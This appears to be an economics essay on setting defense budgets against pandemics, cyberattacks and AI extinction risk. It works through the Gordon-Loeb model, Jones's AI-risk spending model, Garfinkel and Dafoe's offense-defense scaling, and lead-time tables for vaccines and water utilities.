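The basic rule is to keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Let *R*(*z*) be the expected loss that remains after spending *z*. The total cost to society is *z* + *R*(*z*), which is lowest where

−*R*′(*z*) = 1.

The left side is the loss that one more dollar of defense spending prevents. A large risk alone therefore does not justify a large budget. If no amount of spending can reduce a $100 billion risk, the best budget is zero.

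Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, applied this reasoning to vaccine factories. They used Marani's records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate a yearly chance of about 1 percent for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They relied on a corrected version of the study behind the older 2 percent figure, so the expected US loss based on that figure, $320 billion a year, should be closer to $160 billion. That is still 16 times the US biodefense budget. They put the expected global loss at $712 billion a year, made up of $519 billion for the value of lives lost, $112 billion in lost economic output and $81 billion in lost schooling.

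They then priced a program that would spend $60 billion on factories and supplies before the next pandemic and $5 billion a year on upkeep. The program would let the world make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its population in six months. Waiting until a pandemic began and then building as fast as possible would reach that total about seven months later. Building early would prevent an extra $539 billion of losses in the next serious pandemic at an extra cost of $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion. The extra cost is below $60 billion because the program could rent out its factories in years without a pandemic and would have less to build during one.

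The authors also tried a smaller and a larger program, which shows how the return falls as spending grows.

| Up-front spending ($ billion) | Net gain over waiting ($ billion) | Gain per additional up-front dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 303 | $10.10 |
| 60 | 504 | $6.70 |
| 113 | 705 | $3.80 |

These gains are net of costs, so the best program size is the one at which the last column reaches zero. The column is still above zero at $113 billion, but the paper favors the $60 billion program because a larger one might drive up the price of factories or exceed what governments could agree on.

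The United States would gain $61 billion by doing its share alone. Scaled by population, that share would cost about $2.5 billion up front and $0.2 billion a year. The up-front cost is a little more than the combined 2026 funding for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza.

The least certain input is the chance of a pandemic worse than any on record. The main estimate excludes pandemics deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Without that cap, the expected loss doubles to $1,486 billion a year and the program's gain rises to $1,255 billion. If pandemics arrive half as often as assumed, the gain falls to $293 billion. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were 20 times rarer than assumed, so the case for building early is much more robust than any of the dollar figures. An engineered pathogen could be worse than the 1918 flu, but historical records can't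 show how likely that is. The model also assumes that the epidemic rate of the past 20 years will continue, so it doesn't account for AI.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known model of security spending, from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), describes a single firm that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability *t* and, if the firm adds no protection, succeeds with probability *v*. A successful attack costs the firm λ, so the expected loss without added protection is *E* = *t* × *v* × λ.

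Spending *z* lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They assume that each extra dollar helps, that it helps less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings the risk to zero. They worked through two families of functions that fit these assumptions:

*S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1),

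where α and β measure how well protection works. In both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/*e* of its expected loss, or about 37 percent.

The derivation is short for the second family, in which each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. The expected loss after spending *z* is *Ee*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective protection is. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one gives *kEe*^(−*kz*) = 1. The best amount is then *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*, and as a share of the expected loss it is

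*z*/*E* = ln(*kE*)/(*kE*).

The function ln(*y*)/*y* peaks at *y* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*. The table shows the formula's results for a company with an expected loss of $1 million.

| Risk removed by the first $100,000 | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 15% | $299,000 | $615,000 |
| 24% | $368,000 | $364,000 |
| 50% | $279,000 | $144,000 |
| 90% | $136,000 | $43,000 |

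The company spends nothing when protection works badly, the most when it works moderately well, and fairly little when it works very well, because a small amount is then enough. The least known input is how much risk each dollar removes. In this example, the company's spending ranges from zero to $368,000 depending on that input, with the same $1 million at stake.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to spend nothing to protect its most exposed information. In one of their examples from the second family, with $400,000 at stake, spending pays only if an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10 and 70 percent of the time. This rule may be sensible for a company whose plans are likely to leak anyway, but it would be a bad one for a town's water supply because the residents can't simply accept the loss.

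*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved the 37 percent rule for a much wider class of functions. It requires the logarithm of the remaining risk to be convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A convex curve never falls below its tangent. If *E* is the expected loss with no spending and *R* is the expected loss left at the best level of spending *z*, the tangent at *z* gives ln *E* ≥ ln *R* + *z*/*R*. With *y* = *z*/*R*, this becomes *z*/*E* ≤ *ye*^(−*y*), and the right side is never more than 1/*e*. The condition is reasonable for a firm that can choose among many independent protections, because it will buy the best value first.

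The rule fails when protection works only as a complete package. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed a smoothness condition, the share came arbitrarily close to 100 percent. For example, if a $950,000 system removes a $1 million expected loss entirely, and half the system removes only half the loss, the company should buy all of it. Replacing old pump controllers may be closer to this case than to choosing among many small improvements.

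The Gordon-Loeb model also treats the threat from attackers as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the full potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb amount is too low in a broad range of cases.

Setting a national budget at 37 percent of reported losses would therefore be a mistake. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model. Their percentage also applies to the loss a firm would expect without the added protection, whereas published figures, such as the White House economists' $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016, cover only losses that happened despite protection. The company in the last row of the table, for example, spends the right amount even though it spends three times its remaining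 loss.

### What private firms leave out

A firm that follows the Gordon-Loeb model will still spend less than is best for society, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose the company in the 24 percent row has customers who would lose another $4 million on average. The company spends $368,000, but the best amount for the company and its customers combined is $954,000. The additional $586,000 would prevent about $1.46 million of losses, of which only $291,000 would be the company's own. The company has no reason to spend the extra money unless customers, insurers or the law require it to.

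Gordon and colleagues extended their model to such cases in 2015. They found that counting harm to others raises the best amount to spend by at most 37 percent of that expected harm, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). The harm is the most uncertain input, since few companies track what a breach costs their customers. If the customers in the example stood to lose $1 million instead of $4 million, the best total would fall to about $620,000.

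Firms on a shared network also protect one another, because a secure computer can't pass on an infection. In Lelarge's model, security investment is always below the best level for the network as a whole. In some cases, a firm has less incentive to invest as more of the others invest, because it can rely on their protection. A subsidy for some firms could then lead others to invest less, which is an argument for security requirements that apply to every firm.

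The gap is much wider for vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021, according to an estimate that Glennerster and colleagues cite. A manufacturer that receives a fixed price per dose also earns nothing extra for delivering sooner. Glennerster and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for factory capacity, as the European Commission did in 2023, instead of promising to buy doses. Governments face a weaker version of the same problem, since a country that builds early leaves more of the scarce supplies to others during a pandemic but isn't compensated for that benefit.

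### Jones's model of extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones concedes that nobody showed 4 percent to be the right amount, and he built a model to estimate how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.

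In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for ten years. At the end of that period AI either causes extinction or doesn't, and people who survive live out their normal lives. The person is selfish and places no value on future generations. If spending is *x*, the chance of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*ax*).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *a* measures how well the spending works. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

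*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *W*,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *W* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for *W*, the right side is 1.8 percent.

The full calculation gives a much higher number. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that money could remove half of it, and that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. An approximation shows how these inputs work together:

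*s* ≈ φδ₀*W* − 1/(ξ*n*),

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and *n* is the number of years. The first term is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk. *W* is about 120 here, because people will be ten years older when the danger comes and the model discounts the future. That makes the first term 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 60 percent of a year's income. The second term subtracts 20 percent because the spending works imperfectly. The result of 40 percent is too large for the approximation to be accurate, since people become less willing to give up consumption as they have less of it. The exact answer is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

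| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 20 years, not ten | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

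As in the Gordon-Loeb model, very effective spending lowers the best budget because less of it is needed.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The average isn't quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which inputs are correct.

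Spending nothing is best when the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar prevents about $3 of harm in the main case. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the first dollar would prevent about 30 cents of harm, and the best budget would be zero. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether to spend anything if their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Jones's 1 percent is well below the median answers of 5 or 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers, but those answers are also guesses.

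How well the spending would work is even less certain than the size of the risk. Nobody has tried to reduce extinction risk on this scale, so no data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones also doesn't specify what the money would buy. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, about ten times what the government spends on biodefense and cyber defense together, so most of it would have to go to things no agency has yet planned. The model is a good argument that society should look hard for ways to reduce the risk, but it can't be used to set the budget of any particular program.

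Jones's result doesn't depend on caring about people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They think democratic governments can't ask people alive today for the extreme sacrifices that arguments from the far future would require.

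### When attackers and defenders both spend more

AI lets both attackers and defenders do more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides increase their efforts in proportion, and showed that the ratio of attack spending to the defense spending it offsets can change as the sums grow. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million offsets $2 million.

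Their software model has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine usable ones, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

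This pattern appears when four conditions hold. A defender can stop attacks at a weak point by covering it fully, and with enough money can cover every weak point. At lower spending, the attacker can find gaps. Finally, an attack does real damage unless it is stopped at every weak point. Ground invasions also fit, since an army large enough to hold its whole border leaves no gap to break through.

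Missile attacks on a ship probably don't fit this pattern. If an attacker fires ten missiles, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, an average of 0.9 missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, nine get through. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

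The software model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice someone also has to fix it, and maintainers have fixed only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported to them. The table adds the repair step to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
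|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders fix half or less of the vulnerabilities they find, more searching by both sides never gives defenders the advantage. In that case, paying for repairs does more good than paying for more discovery. The share fixed will probably rise above 12 percent in the long run, because maintainers are still working through the reports.

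The total number of flaws is the least known input, so nobody can tell whether software is before or past the peak. Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 findings in two months of autumn 2026, which suggests that defenders are still far from finding nearly all the flaws in open-source code. The economic model also makes the simplifying assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but similar AI models may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. It also assumes that nobody writes new flaws, but programmers do so every day, which hurts defenders.

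Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. The condition that defenders can cover every weak point does not seem to hold in biology, at least while each vaccine protects against only one disease. Masks and clean air come closer to full coverage.

### When waiting for a warning works

Gordon and Loeb, Jones, and Garfinkel and Dafoe all leave out the time it takes to build protection, which can decide whether a government can afford to wait for a warning. Let *B* be the wait for money, *T* the lead time and *L* the diffusion lag, all in months. Waiting until a dangerous capability first appears in a leading model works only if

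*B* + *T* ≤ *L*.

Otherwise people are unprotected for *B* + *T* − *L* months. The table shows one cyber case and one biological case. The cyber lag of four to seven months is measured, but the biological lag of six months is an assumption.

| Defense | *B* | *T* | *L* | Months unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utilities, with technicians hired after the warning | 18 | 24–36 | 4–7 | 35–50 |
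| Water utilities, with technicians already at work | 0 | 3 | 4–7 | 0 |
| Vaccine for most of the world, as with COVID-19 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 19 |
| The same, with spare factories and a vaccine designed in 100 days | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with an approved vaccine and money set aside | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the water case, an appropriation ordinarily takes 18 months, and hiring and training 3,000 technicians takes two to three years. If the technicians were already at work, each would have to visit about five of the 15,000 utilities with critical vulnerabilities, which would take five or six weeks at 50 visits a year. Confirming a new flaw and writing the fix takes about another six weeks, so the whole job would take roughly three months. Emergency money alone would help much less, because it would cut the wait for an appropriation to one month but still leave the utilities unprotected for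 at least a year and a half while the technicians trained.

The world took about two years from detecting COVID-19 to making enough vaccine for 70 percent of its population, and most of that time went to expanding production. Spare factories would cut production to six months, and a vaccine approved in advance would remove the wait for a design. But governments can approve vaccines in advance only for known pathogens. Scientists can't start on a specific vaccine for a new pathogen until someone identifies it, perhaps after an attack, so the diffusion lag may give them no useful time.

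The biological lag, *L*, is the least certain number in the table, and changing it can reverse the result. If a lack of laboratory skill held attackers back for another two years, *L* would be 30 months and even the slow COVID-19 response would be ready in time. If the attacker were a trained biologist who could use a leading model immediately, *L* would be close to zero and even the best-prepared case would leave people unprotected for six months. The cyber result is less sensitive to the lag, since doubling it to 14 months would still leave the utilities without technicians for more than two years.

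Money spent in advance may be wasted, because the warning may never come. Ten years of the $60 billion vaccine program would cost about $110 billion, including upkeep. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity for 1.5 billion more vaccine courses a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion in the COVID-19 pandemic. The program would therefore pay for itself if there were about an 8 percent chance of needing it that much within ten years. A 1 percent yearly chance adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten years, so natural pandemics alone would roughly justify the cost. The water technicians are easier to justify. They would cost about $450 million a year, and even if AI never produced a new kind of attack, they could fix flaws that have been public since before 2017.
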